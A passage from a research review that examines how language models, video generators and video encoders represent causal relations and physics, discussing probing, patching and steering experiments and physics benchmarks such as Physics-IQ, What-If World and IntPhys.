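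This matters for any study that relies only on probes. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B recognised pairs of opposites with up to 98 percent accuracy. They also edited features inside the model, but measured only whether the probe's classification changed. They explicitly make no claim about the model's output, and Xun's results suggest this caution is necessary.

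### "So" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein used sentences about John's exam to test whether LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B distinguish causation, signalled by "so", from antithesis, signalled by "yet". When choosing between "able" and "unable" without examples in the prompt, LLaMA reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral reached 0.80.

To answer correctly, the models have to combine the connective with whether the first clause is favourable, taking any "not" into account. With "so", for example, someone who broke the rules was unable to join the team, while someone who did not break them was able to join. Probes could read both the tone of the verb and the tone of the whole clause, most accurately around layer 10 of LLaMA's 32 layers.

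Patching the connective in the early to middle layers changed LLaMA's answer, but patching it in later layers did not. Patching the last position began to change the answer around layer 15. The information from "so" or "yet" therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt by the middle of the network, where the model combines it with the rest of the sentence. This is good evidence that the model uses the relation between the clauses.

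"John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass" makes sense only because studying normally helps. A version in which John passes presupposes the same causal relation and differs in whether the expected effect occurred. Patching transfers only what differs between two runs, so patching between these sentences cannot isolate that relation, and the result is not evidence that the model represents studying as a cause of passing.

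The models could even do the task without such an arrow, by choosing "able" after a favourable clause and "unable" after an unfavourable one, and reversing the choice after "yet". A sentence like "She studied all night, so she was ___ to stay awake in class" would separate the two explanations, because the rule gives "able" but anyone who knows the effects of a night without sleep would choose "unable".

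### Looking for the arrow itself

To isolate a causal arrow, researchers need texts that differ in the causal relation. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, come closest with CLadder questions that contradict common sense, such as ones set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary CLadder questions and tested it on 80 that contradict common sense. The probe identified the answer supported by the text at least 97 percent of the time in every model, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 53 percent of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models often encode the direction of causation but fail to express it.

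The probe may have learned something simpler. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels for causal direction partly coincide with the format of the question. They therefore built stricter tests from descriptions in which A causes B, A and B have a common cause, or the text reports only a correlation. Some descriptions differed only in the result of an intervention. The probe on Qwen-14B classified all of these correctly, but so did the model, so the earlier gap in accuracy between them had disappeared. When Ding and Zhang trained the probe without the descriptions that differed only in the result of an intervention, its accuracy on the causal ones fell to 8 percent, while the model still answered all of them correctly. The probe had therefore not found a general version of whatever the model used to answer.

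The edits are also hard to interpret. Ding and Zhang took pairs of prompts with opposite causal directions and found the main direction in which their activations differed near the end of Qwen-7B. Removing this activation direction reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts by 96 percent. But removing the main difference between two sets of activations just before the output should make the outputs similar, whatever that difference represents. Removing all linearly readable information about the label reduced the output difference by only 22 percent. Shifting the activations along the direction instead of removing it hardly affected the answers.

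Copying the entire last-position activation from an ordinary question corrected 57 percent of the wrong answers. At that depth the activation may contain little more than "yes" or "no", and copying a random answer would correct about half.

Changing the form of the question gives better evidence that the models extract the direction of causation. Qwen-7B scored 26 percent when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99 percent when asked to choose between an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to A. This shows that the model has information about the direction, but not where it stores that information.

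*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) tries to recover a whole causal graph from a language model's activations. It applies an algorithm that infers hidden variables and their causal graph, using stories with three features that, by common sense, should have an arrow between each pair. This is a small test, because such a graph specifies only the order of the three variables, and there are six possible orders. The graph also describes how features vary across stories, which doesn't show that the model uses the arrows. Showing that would require editing one feature and checking that the model changes its predictions about the features that depend on it, and no others.

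### Which variables do the models use?

The evidence that models use these representations is strongest for the labels that connect characters, objects and their states. Patching those labels produces the specific wrong answer that the proposed mechanism predicts. The evidence is good for the relation between two clauses and partial for maps inferred from a prompt. For places, edits reliably change the word a model gives for some directions, but nobody has shown that they move an object within a scene.

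None of these experiments isolates a link inside the model from a physical cause to its effect. The closest is the model's record of who can see whom in the stories about Bob and Carla. This record determines whether Bob's action changes Carla's belief, it has a direction, and researchers can switch it on by patching. But the story states this link outright, and the model could treat it as a rule about whose facts to look up.

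A similar experiment could test the physical arrow from rain to wet pavement. Suppose it rains in two stories, one set on an open street and the other on a street under a glass roof. A model should predict wet pavement only in the first. Researchers could copy activations from the second story into the first and look for a patch that makes the model predict dry pavement while still reporting rain. They would then add to the first story a cleaning truck that sprays the street. With the same patch applied, the model would predict wet pavement if the patch had removed the arrow from rain to the pavement, but would still predict dry pavement if the patch had merely copied "dry pavement".

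## Physical accuracy of generated video

Generated video allows more exact tests of physical prediction than text does. A language model can describe a falling cup in one sentence, but a video model has to show where the cup is in every frame, and researchers can check that path against the laws of motion.

Most video generators start from random noise and turn it step by step into a clip that fits their inputs. Researchers give the model a picture of a scene in which something is about to happen and a text prompt describing the set-up, then treat the clip as its prediction. Some models also accept a few seconds of earlier video, which shows how fast things are moving. Different noise produces a different clip, so researchers usually generate several. The prompt's wording also affects the clip. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may show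 an apple falling either because it has captured how such scenes change or because the prompt said that the apple falls.

### Recordings, judges and measurements

One way to score a generated clip's physics is to film the real event and measure how closely the clip resembles the recording. But a single starting image rarely determines everything that follows, so a clip can score lower for showing a different outcome that is just as possible.

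Another model can also judge the clips. In *WorldModelBench* (2025), a clip gets a point for each of five physical laws it respects, such as solid objects not passing through each other and liquids flowing naturally. A model can judge events that nobody has filmed, but it may fail to recognise some errors. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *What about gravity in video generation?* that neither people nor models can judge precisely how well a clip follows physical laws, except when it breaks them badly.

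Le and colleagues measure the motion instead. Under a constant force, an object's velocity v changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so

v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1) = 0.

Speeds of 3, 5 and 7 pixels per frame satisfy this equation, while 3, 5 and 6 do not. The deviation from zero served as a training signal for video models. But a model can also reduce the deviation by making the object vanish, so a second signal rewarded it for preserving the object's appearance.

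### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a model can discover physical laws from video alone. They trained standard video generators on clips from a simulator they wrote, in which two-dimensional shapes move and collide according to classical mechanics. The models accurately predicted scenes within the range of the training data, and scaling up improved their predictions for new combinations of familiar elements. The models failed outside that range, and Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not teach them the laws.

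The errors suggested that the models imitated the closest training example. Colour had the most influence on which example they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. Suppose every red object in the training clips moved fast and every blue one slowly. A model that imitates the closest example would then match a fast blue disc to the blue objects, because colour counts for more than speed, and slow the disc down as if its colour affected its motion.

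These 2024 models learned from simulated shapes. Like the network that predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of force, they were trained on a task that hardly required a rule that would also cover other cases.

In *Dreaming in Distribution* (November 2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues tested more recent models on real footage. They collected 1,487 clips of accidents and cooking mistakes and cut each one at the moment when the mishap became unavoidable, such as when a running child begins to stumble. Without further guidance, the video models tended to turn the scene back into a routine action. Their continuations came closer to the real ones when the prompt included a description of what was about to go wrong, written by a language model that had seen only the same opening. The openings therefore contained clues that the video models did not fully use on their own.

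Peddi and colleagues call these clips out-of-distribution because they depart from everyday routine, but the developers' training data are not public, so the models may have seen many similar accidents. Both studies found that models tend towards familiar cases, but the tasks differed. Kang and colleagues' models had to extrapolate a law to new conditions, while Peddi and colleagues' had to recognise an unusual event, often from only a second or two of video. A model that tends to generate the most common continuation can fail Peddi and colleagues' test even if it would show the fall correctly once it had begun.

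### Physics-IQ and its revision

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used test based on real recordings. Most of its 66 experiments involve solid objects or fluids, and the rest cover optics, heat and magnetism. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and must predict the remaining five seconds. In an example from *GEOPHYS* (2026), the frame shows the first domino in a row tipping but not yet touching the second.

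Three of the test's four measures compare where things move in the clip and in the recording. One of these also compares when they move, and another compares how much they move. The fourth measure compares individual pixels. A real experiment never repeats exactly, so the second recording shows how much agreement to expect. The 2025 study found that the physical understanding of models such as Sora and Runway was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

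Some of the errors came from the test itself. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but gave no indication of its speed. In 59 recordings, the score also depended on movements that had nothing to do with the experiment's result, such as those of the apparatus. Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults and gave every experiment equal weight. The new score for one video is

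¼ × [ min(1, r₀/v₀) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃) ],

where v₀ is the pixel error of the generated clip, v₁ to v₃ are its three measures of agreement in movement, and the r values are the same quantities for the second real recording. If the areas of movement in the two recordings overlap by 0.8 and the generated clip reaches 0.4, for example, the clip gets half the marks for that measure. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

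The corrections changed the ranking of the six models tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third place and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a commercial service's score can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives more recent scores on the revised test:

| | From one image | From three seconds of video |
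|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a forecast added | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, choosing one of ten clips | 45.8 | 52.1 |

The last two rows show the study's own method, which gives the generator a forecast of the scene from a separate network and trains it to keep that forecast up to date. The prompt affects the score about as much as this method does. With shorter prompts, Cosmos 3 Nano scored only 30.2 from an image and 38.8 from video. We therefore can't tell from a low score how much of the error is physical, since the model may also have got the set-up wrong or generated another possible outcome.

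### Measuring a thrown ball

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid this dependence on recordings by measuring relationships that any correct clip should satisfy. Their October 2026 test has 40 tasks in areas including mechanics, optics, melting and magnetism. For each task, they gave eight models the same picture and prompt and generated four clips per model, 1,280 in all. Software then tracked the objects and measured quantities such as angles, periods and water levels.

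In one task, someone throws a ball at 45 degrees and it lands at the height from which it started. If its initial speed is v and gravity is g, its maximum height H and range R are

H = v² sin²45° / 2g = v²/4g and R = v² sin 90° / g = v²/g.

So H/R should be 1/4, whatever the speed and the strength of gravity. The scale of the picture doesn't matter either, because both distances can be measured in pixels. If the ball lands 400 pixels away, it should have risen 100 pixels. If it rose 140, the ratio is 0.35 and the error e is 0.10.

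Most measurements convert such an error, e, into a score of 1/(1 + e/a), where a sets how strict the test is. With an illustrative a of 0.10, the ball would score 0.5. The physics score P is 100 times the average score across the task's measurements. A judging model also gives a score C from 0 to 100 for whether objects persist and the experiment remains visible. The total is 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and only 0.15C otherwise. With P = 50, a clip with C = 90 would get 56 points and one with C = 70 would get 10.5.

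The ratio alone can't establish that the flight is correct. A ball moving along the right curve at constant speed would also pass, although a real ball slows down on the way up. The ratio also depends on the launch angle θ, since H/R = tan θ/4. A throw at 50 degrees that followed gravity perfectly would give 0.30 and lose marks for the wrong launch angle.

The table gives total scores for the three best models on some of the tasks.

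| | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Two pendulums of different mass | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Thrown ball | 29.1 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| All 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

Every free-fall clip passed the check for visual consistency, yet the eight models averaged only 26.6 points. The balls fell smoothly, but for most of them the distance fallen did not grow as the square of the time. No model got any physics points for the ice with a stone inside. Seedance's 15 points are the maximum for a consistent clip with the wrong physics.

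The measurements seem accurate under ideal conditions, because simulated clips that obeyed physical laws scored 97.5 on physics. They are less certain for generated clips. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of clips, the software's ranking matched a person's in 52 percent of cases, while people matched each other in 57 percent. A judging model's direct verdict matched a person's in 43 percent.

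Gao and colleagues did not test Veo, Sora, Kling or Grok Imagine, so current models may be able to beat the best score, 57.76 out of 100.

### The case for general visual reasoning

The most optimistic assessment of video models is *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, in which Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 pictures and instructions for 62 kinds of task. They report that nobody had trained it for these tasks, and they measured seven tasks in more detail. The 18,384 videos covered tasks ranging from finding the edges of objects to solving mazes. In the physics examples, Veo 3 could show some objects floating and others sinking, air resistance slowing a fall, and someone removing objects from a pile in an order that kept the rest standing.

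The maze results are harder to explain as imitation of familiar footage, because the walls of each maze determine which moves are possible. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Veo 3 was still far from reliable. If the attempts were independent, its 78 percent score implies that at least about 14 percent of its single attempts succeeded.

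A language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved some tasks itself, including the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes and certain other important tasks from the picture alone, so the language model is less likely to have solved those.

Wiedemer and colleagues' results are good evidence that broad training on video produces skills that a model can apply to new tasks. They also weaken any argument that generalizes from Kang and colleagues' simple simulator to large pretrained models. The results are weaker evidence about physical accuracy, because Wiedemer and colleagues did not measure physics quantitatively and counted a single success in twelve attempts as a sign of an ability. Planning a route around walls is also a different skill from predicting how far a car will slide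 on ice.

### Changing one condition

Nearly all the tests so far concern prediction in a single scene. A model could pass many of them without knowing how the outcome depends on any one condition. For example, it might always show a car braking smoothly, but produce the same stopping distance whether the driver brakes gently or hard. The two pendulums are a partial exception, because researchers can compare the effects of different masses within one scene. To test interventions more generally, researchers have to change one condition, keep the others the same and check whether the outcome changes correctly.

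*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests video models on a fall, a collision and an object passing behind another, using computer graphics to vary the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance. The best open model tested, MiniMax H3, succeeded in 36 percent of clips. This figure doesn't measure physics alone, because a clip also fails if the background shifts or an object changes appearance. MiniMax H3 and Cosmos 3 Super both scored above 0.9 out of 1 for physical plausibility and failed mostly on other grounds.

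CRONOS also measures how much each change affects the quality of the clips, relative to the effect of new random noise. Changing the viewpoint had a large effect in every model, although moving the camera does not alter the physics. Recolouring an object usually had the least effect, which is encouraging given Kang and colleagues' finding about colour. But because the measure compares the quality of clips rather than the outcomes they show, a model that showed every object falling equally badly would count as consistent, and one that showed heavy and light objects behaving identically could go undetected. These results therefore mostly concern how well prediction holds up in different scenes, and provide little evidence about how models respond to physical interventions.

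*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests such responses more directly. Each of its 319 cases consists of a real picture from a car or a robot and two prompts that differ in one physical condition. In one case, a van drives alongside the car at the same speed, and the car either accelerates or brakes hard. The prompts don't mention which vehicle ends up ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each clip separately and then the pair. It agrees with people 82 percent of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. The table shows the percentage of checks passed for six of the nine models.

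| | Single clips | Pairs | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |

The last column best measures a model's response to an intervention. The score for pairs also includes a check that the backgrounds match, which a model could pass by producing the same clip twice.

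Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which both clips look right but don't differ as they should, though such pairs are uncommon. Both clips passed every separate check in 314 of the 2,871 cases (nine models, each tested on 319 pairs), and the outcome was wrong in only 8 percent of those 314. Most wrong outcomes must therefore have come from pairs in which at least one clip had a visible fault, such as the car not doing what the prompt said. The models often failed to carry out the intervention or keep the scene intact, and in those cases the test couldn't show whether they would have predicted the intervention's effects.

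The results also depend on which condition changes. Models produced the right difference in 40 percent of cases when the change was to the force or extent of an action, but in only 14 percent when it was to a surface's friction and 7 percent when it was to an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond better to conditions with easily visible effects than to hidden properties. This can't be the whole explanation, because models succeeded in only 16 percent of cases when obstacles changed, and a collision with a traffic cone is easy to see.

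*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) makes the correct outcome easier to establish. It creates 2,832 variants of simulated scenes by deleting, moving or resizing one object, or changing its mass, and reruns the simulation for each. This shows what should happen after every change, including changes of mass, which leave the first frame identical.

### Shaking a lamp

The strongest evidence that video models can learn to respond correctly to an intervention comes from a simpler, simulated setting. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given the first frame, the lamp's dimensions and the ceiling's motion, the models had to generate the lamp's motion. The training objective was only to reproduce the video, with no term for physical laws.

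On 24 new cases, the researchers halved the shaking, switched it to a different pattern or stopped it after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. They compared the resulting change in the lamp's motion with the true change:

N = size of (generated change − true change) / size of true change.

A model passed a case if its N was below 0.5, where 0 is a perfect response. The adapted Wan model passed 60 of the 63 cases, four other models passed between 53 and 63 each, and SANA passed 27. A model that ignored the alteration would have had an N above 0.74 in every case. Because the original and altered versions share the same first six seconds, a model can't pass by predicting an average earthquake.

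This was easier to learn from the training clips than from ordinary footage, where people's actions often depend on things that also affect what happens next. An earthquake doesn't depend on how a lamp is swinging, so the clips resemble an experiment in which someone moves the ceiling at random.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned more than an approximate swing. A pendulum's period grows slightly with the angle θ from which it starts:

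T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16), with θ in radians.

A pendulum's period is about 7 percent longer when it is released at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees. This effect contributed only 0.74 percent as much to the squared movement in the training clips as the basic swing did, yet five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. From a single picture, only Wan reproduced it, and not in every run. The adapted Hunyuan model left a lamp released at 60 degrees hanging motionless in the air, but continued the swing correctly when it first saw the lamp moving. A model can therefore produce a wrong clip because it misjudged the starting state, even if it has learned how that state should change. One way to tell whether a model misjudged the state or never learned how it changes is to look inside the model, as *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) does for the speed and direction of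 moving balls.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two networks on the same clips without pretraining them as video generators. These networks made errors about half as large as Wan's on familiar kinds of case, but extrapolated worse. When lamps were shorter or longer than any in training, the swings in Wan's clips matched a length outside the training range in all 36 tests, compared with 14 to 18 for the other two networks. When the picture showed three lamps, both of these networks merged them into one, while all six pretrained models kept them apart. Kang and colleagues' finding that models imitate the closest example may therefore apply mainly to models without broad pretraining.

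The experiment shows that pretrained models can learn a causal model of hanging lamps from video, at least for a single object seen from the side against a black background. It doesn't show that they already had one, because none of the six models could produce a normal swing before fine-tuning. Brief events remained difficult. In a version with a rocking block, the block lost only 31 percent as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor.

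### What would have happened otherwise

The altered earthquakes also serve as counterfactuals, because nothing random affects the lamp and everything before the change stays the same. In most real scenes, a hidden disturbance also affects the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't by itself determine what a different action would have caused under the same hidden disturbance, however much data it has.

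The study offers an approximation that combines the model's predictions with the observed outcome:

counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action.

Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading north will travel 100 metres, but an unseen current also carries it 30 metres east. If the boat headed west instead, the model would predict 100 metres west. The formula adds the current's 30 metres east to that prediction, giving 70 metres west. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variance explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, without retraining the models.

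The approximation works when the action and the disturbance are separate forces whose combined effect builds up smoothly. It could fail badly if the westward course led past a rock, because a small error in the boat's position might then determine whether the boat hit the rock.

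## What has been found inside video models

A video model that generates a clip of a ball falling at the wrong rate may never have learned how things fall, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. The clip looks the same either way, so researchers have begun to probe and edit the activations of video models, as others did with Othello networks and language models. Some study video generators, and others study video encoders, which turn a clip into activations useful for other tasks.

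### Predicting pixels and predicting descriptions

Developers train the two best-known encoders by cutting a clip into small patches, hiding many of them and having the network predict the hidden ones from the rest. VideoMAE predicts the missing pixels. V-JEPA, from Meta, predicts the activations that a second network computes from the hidden patches. This second network is a slowly updated copy of the encoder being trained, so V-JEPA learns which features to represent while it learns to predict them.

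When a ball rolls past a tree, VideoMAE is penalised for every leaf it draws in the wrong place, even though the leaves' positions are unpredictable. V-JEPA can omit the leaves from its representations and keep the ball's path. According to the survey *World Models*, V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video allowed it to plan a robot arm's movements. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports that models in this family still capture three-dimensional geometry less well than encoders trained to produce the same representation for altered copies of an image.

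### Surprise at impossible events

V-JEPA doesn't draw its predictions, so nobody can check them by watching a clip. Researchers instead borrow a test from psychology. Infants tend to look longer at an event that violates their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. For V-JEPA, the equivalent of looking time is its prediction error:

surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual description of the next frames.

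Each test gives the model two nearly identical clips, one of them physically impossible. The model succeeds if the impossible clip causes more surprise. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA succeeded on 98 percent of pairs in IntPhys, a collection of simple animated scenes. It scored 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, two other collections. A version of VideoMAE and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks, though both language models are long out of date. V-JEPA scored above chance after training on only 128 hours of video.

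V-JEPA's success depended on the kind of event. A smaller version scored 98 percent on whether objects need support, compared with 58 percent for untrained networks, but showed no clear gain over them on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to track precise contacts. They chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each model and property, so the results reflect favourable settings.

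*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes and a moving camera, and hides objects for longer. Its clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either bounces off course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so a model can't succeed by always rating one motion as more surprising than the other. The test is therefore a simple check of whether a model accounts for the effect of an intervention, in this case adding a brick.

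| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The high scores on IntPhys didn't carry over to harder scenes, even though most IntPhys 2 scores are the best of about a dozen runs. Memory may account for part of the drop. The encoders process a short window of frames at a time, so once the brick is out of the window, the model can't register surprise when the ball moves as if the brick weren't there. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out another problem, which is that researchers usually add up surprise over a large part of the clip, so the total can reflect differences unrelated to the impossible event.

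### A jump a third of the way through the network

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones, to find which layers carry that distinction. They probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the early layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through, in a region they call the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably do so. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

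In simulated videos of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the emergence zone onwards. Before the zone, signals about direction were tied to particular places in the picture, but after it, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half. Accuracy also jumped at the zone for a probe that detected shuffled frames, but not for probes that counted objects or classified images. The jump therefore seems specific to tasks that require following a scene over time.

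The researchers then blocked attention between nearby patches and frames in the emergence zone:

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby frames | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby patches and frames, shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both motion tasks depend on local attention, while image classification hardly does. The two motion tasks do not always fail together, however. In the second row, plausibility judgements fall to chance although direction is still readable. In the third, some ability to judge plausibility remains, but direction is almost unreadable.

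Joseph and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that the probes use. The angles between the motion and plausibility subspaces averaged 69 to 83 degrees, where 90 means no overlap. The subspace for the ball's direction contained 7 to 13 percent of the plausibility subspace, about as much as two random subspaces of those sizes would share.

Finally, the researchers tried to change the direction of motion stored in V-JEPA 2. Single neurons respond most strongly to particular directions, and their preferences together form a ring covering the full circle, but editing only this ring had little effect. The researchers therefore used one probe after another to find and remove information about direction, until no probe could read it. This took dozens of dimensions. They then set all these dimensions to values that meant 90 degrees. Before the edit, a separate probe read a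 direction that was on average 83 degrees from this target. Editing with one to five of the original probes left an error above 50 degrees, and editing with 20 reduced it to 12.

### Five predictions from physics engines

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores a few numbers for each object and uses them for every calculation. Psychologists have suggested that people have something similar. Joseph and colleagues list what one would expect to find if video encoders did too:

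| A physics engine would | In the encoders |
|---|---|
| work out acceleration from velocity | both become readable at the same stage |
| store horizontal and vertical velocity | speed and direction fit better |
| reuse direction of motion for other tasks | direction and plausibility barely overlap |
| store each variable in a few dimensions | direction takes dozens |
| keep an object's motion in one place | direction becomes readable from many patches |

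They conclude that the encoders represent physics in a distributed, task-specific way. The rows differ in how well they support this. The simulated balls that accelerated all started from rest and had constant acceleration, so their average speed was proportional to their acceleration. Over a clip of two-thirds of a second, a ball accelerating at 6 metres per second squared averages about 2 metres per second. A probe for acceleration could therefore have been detecting average speed. The second row concerns only the choice of coordinates, and a physics engine could use speed and direction just as well.

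The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. IntPhys includes objects that vanish and cubes that turn into cones, which can be detected without information about the direction of motion. Even where direction matters, a network could use it to judge whether an event is possible, then store that judgment separately from the direction. A better test would change the network's stored direction for a ball and check whether its surprise score for the ball's later path changes accordingly.

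Given the last two rows, researchers are unlikely to find a single neuron or vector for direction in these encoders. A causal graph could still treat a group of 40 dimensions as one node, if researchers can set the group as a unit and everything that depends on direction responds. Some of the dimensions may also hold copies of the same information, since a new probe can find another copy after one is removed. It would be a more serious problem if the network used one version of direction to judge plausibility and another to predict a path, because a graph derived from one task would then be wrong for the other.

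### Whose output does an edit change?

The edit by Joseph and colleagues changed the output of another probe. They did not test the edit with V-JEPA 2's predictor, which could have shown whether the ball's predicted position also changed, so their result does not show that the edit changed the model's predictions about the world.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports control over whether a small VideoMAE represents a clip as physically possible. A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, here "physically impossible". Alam took this vector from the weights of a linear probe and added the vector, multiplied by α, to the activations at layer 5. The probe then classified every test clip as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

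The same probe supplied the vector and judged the result. Its score is w·f + b, and the vector is w divided by its length |w|, so the edit changes the score to

w·f + b + α|w|.

A large enough α will therefore produce any probe reading, even if the network never uses the vector. The experiment changed only this reading. Alam also found that edits from layer 6 onwards had no effect. The probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so those edits could not have changed the reading, and their failure is not evidence for Alam's conclusion that the network represents physics in the earlier layers. Before any editing, the probe was right about 70 percent of the time at layer 5 and almost as often at the first layer.

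In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong so that a game-playing program could practise inside them. IRIS turns each picture into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones. Linear probes on IRIS read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85, though the part that turns pictures into tokens already gave 0.83. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction changed the predicted tokens, and larger shifts changed them more, with a correlation of 0.97.

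The correlation shows that the predictions are sensitive to these directions. Zhang measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to where the edit should have put it. Almost any edit would change a prediction more as it grew stronger, and Zhang did not compare these edits with edits in random directions.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* sets a much harder test. Its network predicts the motion of two colliding discs, carrying 192 numbers from one time step to the next. The researchers compared its activations in pairs of runs that were identical until one disc's velocity changed, and found the few dimensions that best captured the differences. They then fitted a formula that converts any requested change in velocity into an edit to the activations. They applied the edit once, let the network predict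 the next 12 steps by itself, and compared the result with the correct path from a simulator.

Edits in one or two dimensions failed, but edits in four were enough. In three newly trained networks, 71 to 100 percent of edits met all the criteria, depending on the network and whether the discs collided. Random edits of the same size did not produce the requested path. The formula also worked when both components of a disc's velocity changed at once, although the researchers had fitted it only to changes in one.

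This edit clearly changes a prediction about the world, and the change lasts, whereas successful edits in Rayworld faded after one frame. The edit is made in only four dimensions, but after one step nearly all of its effect has spread to the rest of the 192. Edits to a disc's position failed the test because they passed the basic accuracy check no more often than random edits or no edit at all. The network received positions and velocities as numbers, and its training data included altered trajectories, so the result may not carry over to models that learn from ordinary video.

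In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, the same two researchers, Liu and Chen (2026), removed information from similar networks. Removing a direction associated with contact worsened collision predictions more than twice as much as removing a comparable random direction. Removing a direction associated with hidden objects also did damage, which would have looked like a success without the comparison, but removing a random direction did slightly more.

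### Do video generators store more physics than they show?

Video generators start from noise, so it is hard to see how they would process a real clip. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards, from a finished clip to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the activations along the way. They then used linear probes on these activations to distinguish possible clips from impossible ones in IntPhys and InfLevel. Accuracy averaged 81 percent for Wan-1.3B, compared with 71 percent for a V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input did no better than chance, so the generators must compute the distinction between possible and impossible clips themselves.

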